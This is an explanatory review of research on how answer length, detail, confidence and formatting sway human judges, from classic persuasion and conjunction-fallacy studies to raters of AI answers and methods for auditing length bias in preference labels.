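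Among students with little to say about the environment, the long arguments shifted opinion about 1.5 points further than the short ones on a 15-point scale. The difference was about 0.2 points in the middle group and about 0.1 among students with the most to say, who responded to the strength of the arguments instead. Those with little to say were, if anything, moved more by the weak arguments than by the strong ones, though that difference may be chance.

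This experiment is close to a direct demonstration of length bias in people who know little about a subject, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge protects against the bias. The effect of length was statistically significant only in the least-informed group, but the test of whether the groups differed was not significant (p < 0.17). With only 8 to 14 students reading each version at each level of knowledge, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect among the better informed. Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge rather than teaching it. Students who could list more about the environment tended to care more about it, so some of the apparent benefit of knowledge could come from motivation.

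Students also rated the speaker as more of an expert when his arguments were long, and this tendency did not clearly depend on how much they knew. But length had no reliable effect on their ratings of the message itself, such as how convincing or carefully thought out it was. Asking readers how good the arguments were is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether length swayed them.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports a later and larger test. Earlier experiments had found that people prefer explanations of psychological findings that mention the brain, even when the brain adds nothing to the explanation. But the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so people may have preferred them for their length. In their first study, Weisberg and colleagues varied length and neuroscience separately. Participants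 read about four findings, such as babies' ability to do simple arithmetic, and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each, from −3 to +3. The good explanations were those given by the original researchers or a textbook, while the bad ones were circular restatements of the finding.

The abstract reports 322 participants, but the method section lists 204 students and 177 online workers, for a total of 381, which matches the sum of the four group sizes. Each participant saw either all long or all short explanations, some good and some bad.

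Long explanations scored 0.22 points higher than short ones on average (0.34 versus 0.12), and good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones (0.58 versus −0.13), so quality made about three times as much difference as length. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 1.8 points. If they followed bell curves, a random long explanation would outscore a random short one about 53% of the time, and a random good one would outscore a random bad one about 61% of the time. The length effect is statistically significant but imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.42 points. Mentioning the brain added 0.23 points, about as much as length did, and each had an effect regardless of the other.

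Participants were better at telling good explanations from bad ones for some of the four findings than for others. The table gives the regression coefficient for each finding, which is roughly half the corresponding gap in ratings.

| Finding explained | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Item 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Item 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Item 4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

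The effect of length was largest for the items where quality made little difference. The length heuristic would predict this, since people should rely on length when they can't judge the content. But there were only four items, and the best-fitting regression model did not include a separate length effect for each one, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

The length effect also has two possible sources. Weisberg and colleagues lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding superfluous wording about psychology, but they started with long neuroscience explanations and shortened them. The overall gap of 0.22 therefore combines a liking for padding with a possible dislike of text that lost something when it was shortened. The whole effect came from women, who rated long explanations at 0.38 and short ones at −0.03, while men rated them at 0.27 and 0.33. Weisberg and colleagues had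 not expected this difference and offer no explanation for it.

Padding does not always help. Weisberg and colleagues cite a study by Fernandez-Duque and others in which adding superfluous neuroscience to an explanation raised people's ratings of it, but adding superfluous social psychology did not. Readers may give credit for extra words only when those words seem to belong in an explanation.

### Longer explanations from a language model

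People also trust AI answers more when they are longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to the answer. Some questions were short-answer trivia, and others were multiple-choice items from academic and professional subjects, on which people without training do little better than chance. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the three models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

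In one set of experiments with 179 participants, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths, each with three levels of expressed confidence. People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, length could not have affected accuracy, because the model chose its answer before the researchers asked for an explanation.

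Expressed confidence also affected people's estimates. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probability, so that low-probability answers sounded uncertain, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length didn't indicate whether an answer was right, because the researchers' instructions had determined it.

Participants may have had good reason to trust longer explanations, since in conversation a person who can explain an answer at length often does know more than one who can't. Length stops being a reliable sign of knowledge when a writer can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one. Like raters working outside their field, the participants had to judge answers they mostly couldn't check. But they were estimating whether one answer was correct, not choosing between two, and length might matter more or less when raters can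 compare a long explanation with a short one.

### Why detail is convincing

Longer statements often contain more detail, and detail can persuade on its own. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, Bell and Loftus (1989) had people read summaries of a robbery and murder trial and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Some read an eyewitness account containing trivial details, such as the items someone had picked up in the shop, and others read a vaguer version. Detailed prosecution testimony made readers more inclined to convict, even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. When witnesses for the two sides contradicted each other, detail helped the side that provided it, especially if the opposing witness admitted not remembering such details. Readers seemed to infer that a witness who remembered the items had paid attention and would also remember a face.

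That inference can be sound if people who know the facts are more likely to give details than people who don't. Suppose half of all witnesses had a good view, and 80% of those who did name the items, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Out of 100 witnesses, 40 with a good view and 20 without one would name the items, so two-thirds of the witnesses who named them would have had a good view. If witnesses without a good view were just as likely to name items, that share would be one-half, the same as among all witnesses, and the detail would not be evidence of a good view. Likewise, a precise figure from a language model for a kettle's electricity use is a reason to trust the answer only if the model is more likely to give a precise figure when it has the right one than when it doesn't.

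Detail can also mislead people about probability. Adding a condition to a claim can never make it more probable, because whenever the longer claim is true, the shorter one is true too. People often judge the longer claim more probable anyway, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the more detailed option.

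Some participants may have understood the question differently. "Bank teller" can seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". When Tversky and Kahneman changed the shorter option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, the share choosing the detailed option fell from 85% to 57%. Critics including Gigerenzer have added that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" or "making a good story" in ordinary speech. They also point out that people make the error much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description. Misreadings therefore explain some of the original 85%, but probably not all of it.

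The effect also appears when each person judges only one statement. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The typical estimate for both events together was about three times as high as for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

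Detail misleads readers when it makes a story more coherent, as it does in both examples. Feminism fits the description of Linda, and an invasion explains a diplomatic crisis. If the extra detail had been that Linda collects tractors, few people would have thought it made the statement more probable, so the examples don't show that people like detail for its own sake. Competent writing tends to supply the kind of detail that makes a story coherent.

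Adding claims to an answer can greatly reduce the chance that all of them are true. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95^10). With thirty such claims, it falls to about 21%. A vague answer with a single claim that is 80% likely to be true is therefore more likely to be error-free than the ten-claim answer, even though each of the ten claims is more credible than the vague one. A reader who judges each claim separately and finds it believable can easily overlook this.

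Real claims are rarely independent. If a model is wrong about how limescale forms, it may get several related claims wrong in the same answer. At the same error rate, this clustering leaves more answers entirely correct than independent errors would. If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true ranges from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, to 95%, if the claims are always all right or all wrong together.

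An answer with errors can still be the better one. Nine useful steps and a wrong date help most readers more than one correct but vague sentence. But one bad claim can outweigh nine good ones, as when an answer about cleaning recommends mixing vinegar with bleach, which releases chlorine gas. Counting probable errors helps a rater only if the rater also considers how much harm each one could do.

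### When extra arguments backfire

More material can also make a message less persuasive. A later version of Chaiken's theory and Petty and Cacioppo's theory both imply that careful readers will think less of a strong case if the writer adds weak arguments to it. Early tests of this gave conflicting results. In *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, Friedrich and colleagues (1996) then varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak arguments and the reader's involvement in a single experiment, again using a message that proposed an exam for final-year students. Adding weak arguments clearly reduced how far the message changed readers' opinions.

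Readers may average the arguments instead of adding them up. If a reader gives two strong arguments 8 points each and a weak one 2, including the weak argument raises the total from 16 to 18 but lowers the average from 8 to 6. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because it implies that nine equally weak arguments should do as well as three, and Petty and Cacioppo found that involved students liked the exam less after nine than after three. Weak arguments may instead prompt objections that count against the proposal itself, and nine would prompt more objections than three.

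How much this restrains length bias in raters depends on what makes an answer long. Careful readers should rate an answer lower if it includes unconvincing reasons. Repetition, pleasantries and restatements of the question give them little to object to, so these may not lower the rating. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, long explanations did better overall, and much of their extra wording was empty rather than wrong.

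A longer argument may also make readers suspect the writer's motives. Catapano, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, showed 369 people an Instagram story that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of cold-brew coffee. Those who saw nine thought the person posting knew more about the coffee but was also more biased, a measure that included having a hidden agenda. They liked the brand slightly more, but were no more interested in trying it. In another experiment, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, and had no overall effect on what people thought of the restaurant or whether they wanted to go.

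Catapano interprets the results as the two impressions canceling out. The experiments show that tripling the number of arguments, or multiplying the reviews by ten, gained little or nothing. The explanation is less certain because the researchers measured perceived expertise and perceived bias but did not vary them directly. They inferred the opposing effects from how those ratings correlated with people's attitudes. Someone who already disliked the look of the coffee might have called the post biased for that reason.

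Suspicion seems to depend on what people regard as normal. In a third experiment, 969 people read between one and ten reviews by the same person. Most (84%) expected a reviewer to leave only one, and the reviewer seemed more biased after just two. Catapano expects the limit to be higher for an editorial or a pitch at a meeting. It may be higher still for a chatbot's answer, since the user has asked for information and answers often run to several paragraphs. A rater also has less reason to suspect a hidden agenda in instructions for descaling a kettle than in ten glowing reviews of one restaurant. The extra paragraphs could therefore make the answer seem more expert without making it seem biased.

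## What sways raters when they compare AI answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who read trivia statements, essays or trial summaries. Raters of AI answers instead compare two texts, often within a few minutes. Studies show that these raters readily notice refusals but miss many factual errors, especially in confident answers. In ordinary comparisons they also tend to choose the longer answer, but the pattern changes when two versions of one answer differ only in a surface feature.

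### Reading and first impressions

Suppose a rater compares two answers about descaling a kettle, one four lines long and the other filling the screen with headings and numbered steps. The rater can see which is longer and better organised before reading either. Reading both takes a minute or two, and checking a claim, such as that limescale raises electricity use by a tenth, takes longer. Length and layout can therefore affect the first impression and how much of each answer the rater reads. A confident tone matters more when the rater decides whether a claim needs checking. If the rater still has no clear preference, any visible difference may settle the choice.

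Even experts don't always read everything. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare pieces of legal work written by a language model. The researchers suggested a limit of 20 minutes per comparison, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. In half of the pairs, one piece was at least 595 words longer than the other. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the extra words alone would take about two and a half minutes to read. Each piece appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers could reuse some of their reading, but many must still have skimmed.

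An early impression can also affect judgments about particular qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found one among crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. In some pairs, one answer was a reply to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly rated this answer lower over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and contradictions, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less accurate or less consistent with itself. They apparently saw faults that weren't there because they had already decided the answer was bad. Conversely, an attractive layout could make an answer seem more accurate.

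Raters' stated values only partly predict which answers they rate highly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the seven qualities did. This may be partly because accuracy, unlike length, can't be measured with a simple count. Still, people who cared more about a quality favoured models that other participants considered strong on it.

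Some raters may have no preference until someone asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging harm rather than style, but someone with no opinion about a topic, such as kettles, is in a similar position and may have no cue except how the two answers look.

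### Checking facts

Hosking and colleagues also studied which errors lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten types of error. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error reduced the overall score.

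Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' opinion of an answer most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the request had much smaller effects. Four types of error had no effect, but they were so rare that the study provides little evidence about whether raters mind them. Poor grammar and spelling were among these, so the experiment doesn't show how much fluency matters.

A small effect of factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or don't notice them, and a second experiment suggests that they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about tone, such as to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each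 group found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left less room for mistakes. Complex language made little difference to how many errors crowdworkers reported, so jargon doesn't seem to hide errors the way a confident tone does.

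The researchers' sample had about 60 answers per instruction, so the 24.6% and 12.5% represent only about 14 and 6 faulty answers. They also knew the purpose of the experiment. The comparison between tones is therefore imprecise, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

The time it takes to check facts probably explains much of that gap. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Anyone who looked up every claim would have earned much less per hour.

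In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare pairs of AI answers and also score single answers, partly on whether they contained invented facts. Most of the raters who gave feedback found comparing easier because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect of an answer. Scoring took longer because they had to search online to check for invented facts. Raters therefore have less reason to check facts when they choose between two answers. When both answers contained invented facts, raters still picked a winner 53% of the time, though one flawed answer can be better than another.

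### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in AI answers, so they knew which ones raters missed. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six versions. One was correct, three contained factual errors, and two contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

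On the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 377 people made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country made another 200. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, although the questions required no special knowledge.

They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. If one answer's rating is d points above another's, its expected score against that answer is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. The table applies this formula to their ratings to give the expected score of the correct 100-word answer against versions with a single change.

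| Change to the correct 100-word answer | Crowd workers | Degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |

Crowd workers penalized a correct answer more for being cut to half its length than for having several major errors added. They penalized bad grammar about as much as the major errors. By the same formula, a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one among crowd workers, while the short correct answer would score 69% among degree holders.

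The crowd workers agreed with the degree holders barely more than chance would predict, so some may have paid little attention. Random choices pull every figure in the table towards 50%, but they alone would not put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy separately, the workers rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally, at 963 and 955 points. This suggests that they missed the errors rather than noticing and disregarding them.

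### Confidence and doubt

Raters seem to penalise expressions of doubt but not to reward emphatic confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the wording of chosen and rejected answers in preference datasets. Raters disfavoured answers with phrases such as "I'm not certain", while phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm sure", were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A plain statement that vinegar dissolves limescale would therefore have an advantage over "I think vinegar may dissolve limescale", but adding "definitely" would not help.

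Users of public comparison sites show a similar tendency. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and compared its marks with the votes. They report a measure called strength:

strength = (2p − 1) × q

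Here q is the share of pairs with both a clear vote and a clear difference in the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which voters chose the answer with more of the trait. Since q can't exceed 1, a positive strength gives a minimum for p and a negative strength gives a maximum. More confident answers had a strength of 0.10, so they won at least 55% of those pairs. Answers that admitted more limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, so they won at most 47.5%. The advantage for confident answers fits the finding about emphatic phrases, because an answer can sound confident just by stating things without qualification.

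Voters may have good reasons to prefer confident answers. Answers that express doubt are often less helpful, and in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, instructing the model to sound uncertain raised its refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Avoiding such answers also makes sense if a model expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. The preference does harm when a correct but cautious answer loses to a confident wrong one. It can also discourage models from giving useful warnings. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence.

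### How often the longer answer wins

In *PARIKSHA*, three raters judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers on a smartphone, choosing either answer or a tie. The answers came from 30 models and were limited to 300 words. The longer answer won slightly more than half the time, and its advantage grew with the difference in length. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often than GPT-4 did.

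The advantage shrank above 100 words. Watts and colleagues suggest that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because many models write poorly in these languages. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar turning point in English, where quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

The longer answers may have been better, so neither result establishes length bias. The models in *PARIKSHA* ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in Indian languages, and the stronger models' answers may have been longer because they included more relevant information.

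The preference for longer replies looks much weaker in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen replies were on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones. Most pairs differed little in length.

However, the average length difference between chosen and rejected replies is a poor measure of how often the longer reply wins. If the replies in every pair differ by g words, and raters choose the longer one with probability p, the average difference is (2p − 1)g. An average of 2.87 words could mean that raters chose the longer reply 60% of the time in pairs that differed by about 14 words, or 51% of the time in pairs that differed by about 144 words. The HH-RLHF figure is therefore compatible with the *PARIKSHA* result.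 The dataset also mixes tasks. A brief refusal may be the best reply to a harmful request, and pairs like that would offset others in which more detail helped.

The results from Chatbot Arena votes are closer to those in *PARIKSHA*. Verbosity had a strength of 0.16, so the more verbose answer won at least 58% of the time when the pair had a clear vote and a clear difference in verbosity. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, and factual correctness, as judged by the language model, had a strength of 0.11. These strengths overlap because an answer with more sections and examples is usually longer.

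Raters also differ in how much weight they give to length, and Chen and colleagues found that these differences were stable. Raters whose written comments asked for longer answers gave length more weight than those whose comments asked for shorter ones. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities in the survey did not predict this. Written comments about actual answers may therefore reveal more about a rater's taste for length than a questionnaire about general values does.

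### Whether expertise helps

Wu and Aji's results suggest that better-educated raters notice errors more often, but not that they care less about length. Wu and Aji report that their degree holders showed the least bias towards longer text, judging by the shares of individual choices. But in the Elo ratings, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by an average of 154 points with degree holders and 93 with crowd workers. Random choices by crowd workers could have reduced their figure, and the degree holders' figure comes from only 200 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which group was more swayed by length.

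The MultiPref dataset gives a clearer comparison because experts and non-experts judged the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of the preference for verbose answers at 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, and at 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. Experts therefore chose the more verbose answer at least 65% of the time, and non-experts at least 68%. The preference was only slightly weaker among experts, perhaps because they were better at spotting useless detail or needed less explanation.

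Raters' training also affects judgments that don't depend on facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers rated the empathy in messages higher than trained experts did. Agreement between the two groups was fairly low, with a median kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One suggested reason is that crowd workers gave credit for apparent good intentions, while experts judged what the message expressed.

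The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, yet length strongly influenced their choices. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The better piece was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. To separate quality from length, the researchers kept the excellent pieces and generated new versions of the weaker ones that were longer than the excellent pieces. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched with an original pair they had judged earlier. They had chosen the excellent piece in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

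Yang and colleagues analyse this with a simple model. Let L be the percentage points that a piece gains by being the longer one, and Q the points that the excellent piece gains from everything else:

- Before the change: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After the change: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the excellent pieces' original 20.3-point advantage was thus associated with length, though the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 43% to 94%. The model assumes that lengthening the weaker piece changed nothing else about it.

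That assumption matters because the new versions may have included more useful analysis, which would justify some of the lawyers' preference for them. In the original pairs, however, a larger difference in length didn't make the lawyers clearly more likely to choose the longer piece. They chose the better piece, which was nearly always the longer one, 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they had been weighing the extra content, a gap of a thousand words should probably have mattered more than one of a hundred. They may instead have assumed the longer piece was more thorough without reading all of it, in which case their experience couldn't have helped them judge the parts they skipped.

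### Ordinary pairs and padded pairs

The preference for longer answers seems to conflict with the results of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The study used a language model to make answers wordier, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Each pair contained two versions of the same answer that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these features. For each feature, three raters judged each of 100 pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged −0.12 across the five features, which means raters slightly tended to reject the altered version.

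Some of the same features were associated with winning in ordinary pairs. The researchers looked at 2,500 pairs from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

The contrast is smaller than the averages suggest. Raters favoured lists even more in the controlled pairs than in the ordinary ones, and favoured jargon less. The correlation with length was nearly the same in both kinds of pair, so the conflict over length is between these controlled pairs and other datasets, such as *PARIKSHA* and MultiPref, where longer answers clearly did better.

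The content of the extra words probably explains much of the difference. In an ordinary pair, the longer answer often includes a step or a warning that the shorter one lacks, whereas a controlled pair is meant to exclude such additions. The turning points in *PARIKSHA* and in Hosking and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since length stopped helping when the added text became repetitive or, possibly, meaningless. But raters also reward text that only looks informative. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study favoured long answers with major errors over short correct ones, even though the extra advice in the long answers was bad.

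Padding may also be easier to spot in a controlled pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice a feature more when it is the only thing that differs. A rater who sees both versions can tell that the longer one makes the same points in more words. Wordier texts tended to do better in the experiments by Wood and colleagues and by Weisberg and colleagues, but each participant saw only one length and couldn't make that comparison. Rating answers from two different models is more like those experiments, because the answers also differ in content and order, and the padding in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

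Raters don't always dislike a feature they notice, since lists did better when they were the main difference between two answers. A controlled pair may make it easier for raters to act on their opinion of a feature, which is favourable for lists and less so for jargon. This explanation fits the results well, but no experiment described here varied how noticeable the padding was while keeping everything else the same.

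Differences between the raters are less likely to be the main cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues used crowdworkers who had passed an assessment for AI-related tasks, and let each of them judge at most three pairs per feature. They required a detailed written reason for every choice and warned that they would reject careless work. Raters who have to explain a choice in writing may look harder for a reason than those who only have to click. But the small gap between experts and non-experts in MultiPref suggests that choosing more qualified raters would not by itself turn a preference for length into a dislike of it. Required explanations might have a larger effect, but the study can't show how much they mattered because every rater had to write them.

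A controlled test would give the same raters both ordinary and padded pairs, and ask only some of the raters for written reasons. A developer who checks raters only on padded pairs could wrongly conclude that length doesn't influence them. The same raters might still choose longer answers in everyday work because those answers contain more claims, including false ones that nobody has checked.

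## Measuring length and style bias in a set of labels

Padded pairs show how raters react to useless words, but most preference labels come from ordinary pairs, in which length and quality vary together, so an audit has to separate the two. The simplest method is to count how often the longer answer wins. Stronger methods are to compare only answers of equal quality, fit a regression, or rewrite answers so that little besides their length differs.

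### The raw win rate and the equal-quality rate

Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is clearly longer. Independent checkers then work out which answer in each pair is better.

| The longer answer is | Pairs | Share won by the longer answer | Number won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 500 | 79% | 395 |
| Equally good | 200 | 56% | 112 |
| Worse | 300 | 30% | 90 |
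| All pairs | 1,000 | about 60% | 597 |

Without the quality checks, the developer would see only the last row. A raw win rate of 60% can't establish length bias, because the longer answers in this set are more often better than worse, so raters who ignored length would also choose them more than half the time. Length bias is measured by the win rate of longer answers among equally good pairs, which is 56%, or 0.24 in log-odds.

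The raw rate can also hide a bias. If the same raters judged a set in which the longer answer was better in 300 pairs and worse in 500, the longer answer would win 237 + 112 + 150 = 499 times out of 1,000. That is a raw rate of about 50%, even though the raters' bias hadn't changed. The raw rate is more useful for comparing batches of similar pairs, since a sudden rise with the same prompts and models suggests that the raters or their instructions have changed.

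The equal-quality rate depends on accurate quality checks. If the checkers also give credit for length, they will call two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse. Raters with the same bias would then split evenly on those pairs and appear unbiased. Checkers therefore need criteria that don't depend on a general impression, such as a list, written before they read either answer, of the steps a good answer must contain. Random mistakes distort the rate less. If checkers marked a tenth of the unequal pairs as equal at random, the rate would rise only from 56% to about 57%.

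Equal quality is easier to establish for questions that need only a short answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 such prompts, including requests for the capital of Australia and for a one-line command. For each prompt, it provides the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and counts the characters a model adds beyond it. An auditor could pair "Canberra" with a correct paragraph that ends in the same word. If raters clearly preferred the paragraph, it would be hard to attribute that preference to content. But raters might treat length differently in tax advice, where a longer answer might contain something they need.

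### How many pairs a test needs

The 200 equal-quality pairs in the example are too few to establish a bias. With 112 wins, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 49% to 63%, so the result is compatible with no bias.

The usual target is 80% power, which means that a study would reach a statistically significant result four times out of five if the bias were real. For a true rate of 56%, tested against 50% at the two-sided 5% level, the required number of pairs is:

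n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)]² / (0.56 − 0.50)² ≈ 540

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A study with 200 pairs would detect this bias only about 40% of the time. If a fifth of all pairs are equal in quality, as in the example, a researcher would have to check about 2,700 pairs to find 540 equal ones.

Detecting a smaller bias takes many more pairs, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the rate and 50%. Detecting a rate of 54% takes about 1,220 pairs. The formula assumes that every pair is independent. If a few raters supply most of the labels, or many pairs share a prompt, the developer needs more pairs than the formula gives.

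### Adding length and style to a regression

A logistic regression uses all the pairs, not just the equal ones. It predicts the log-odds that raters choose answer A from the differences between A and B:

log-odds(A chosen) = a × (difference in quality) + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in style)

The style term can stand for several features, each with its own coefficient, such as the number of headings or list items. In the example, let q be 1 when the longer answer is better, 0 when the two are equal and −1 when it is worse. The fitted equation for the longer answer's chance of winning is then:

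log-odds(longer chosen) = 0.24 + 1.09q

This gives 79% for q = 1, 56% for q = 0 and 30% for q = −1, matching the table. The 0.24 is again the length bias, now estimated more precisely because the fit uses all 1,000 pairs. Its 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.38, compared with −0.04 to 0.52 from the equal pairs alone.

The extra precision depends on assuming that length adds the same amount in every group, and that the quality gap is the same size whether the longer answer is better or worse. Suppose the longer answer is usually much better when it includes a step the shorter one omits, and only slightly worse in the cases where it is worse. The regression would then attribute part of that quality advantage to length.

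Leaving out quality is a larger problem. If the developer never checked quality and dropped the first term, the regression would estimate the effect of length at 0.39, which is the raw win rate of 60% expressed in log-odds. A regression also cannot separate length from quality if the two almost always vary together, as in the original pairs of legal work in *JudgmentBench*.

### Rewriting answers twice

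Controlled pairs avoid much of this difficulty because the researcher changes the length deliberately. The researcher can have a language model rewrite an answer to be longer or shorter, then compare the result with the original. But language models often change other things too, such as spelling or layout, and raters may respond to those changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. To test length on an answer that is already long, they have a language model shorten it and then lengthen the shortened version. They compare the two rewrites with each other and set the original aside. Both versions have now passed through the rewriter, so its habits should affect both about equally. For a reward model with scores R, the effect of length on one answer is:

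- Originally long: R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened)
- Originally short: R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened)

The average over many answers estimates how much length changes the score.

To check the method, the researchers tested a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 with its typos. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original would make the opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gave a difference of zero. Across the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite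 estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues also tested several leading reward models, and estimated a much smaller effect of length with the double rewrite than by simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that the models' apparent length bias may come mainly from the simple comparison, because longer answers also differ in other ways. Rewriting each of 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60.

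The same method works for human labels if raters choose between the two rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their controlled pairs this way. With 100 pairs per feature, they could reliably detect a preference of about 64% but not one of 56%.

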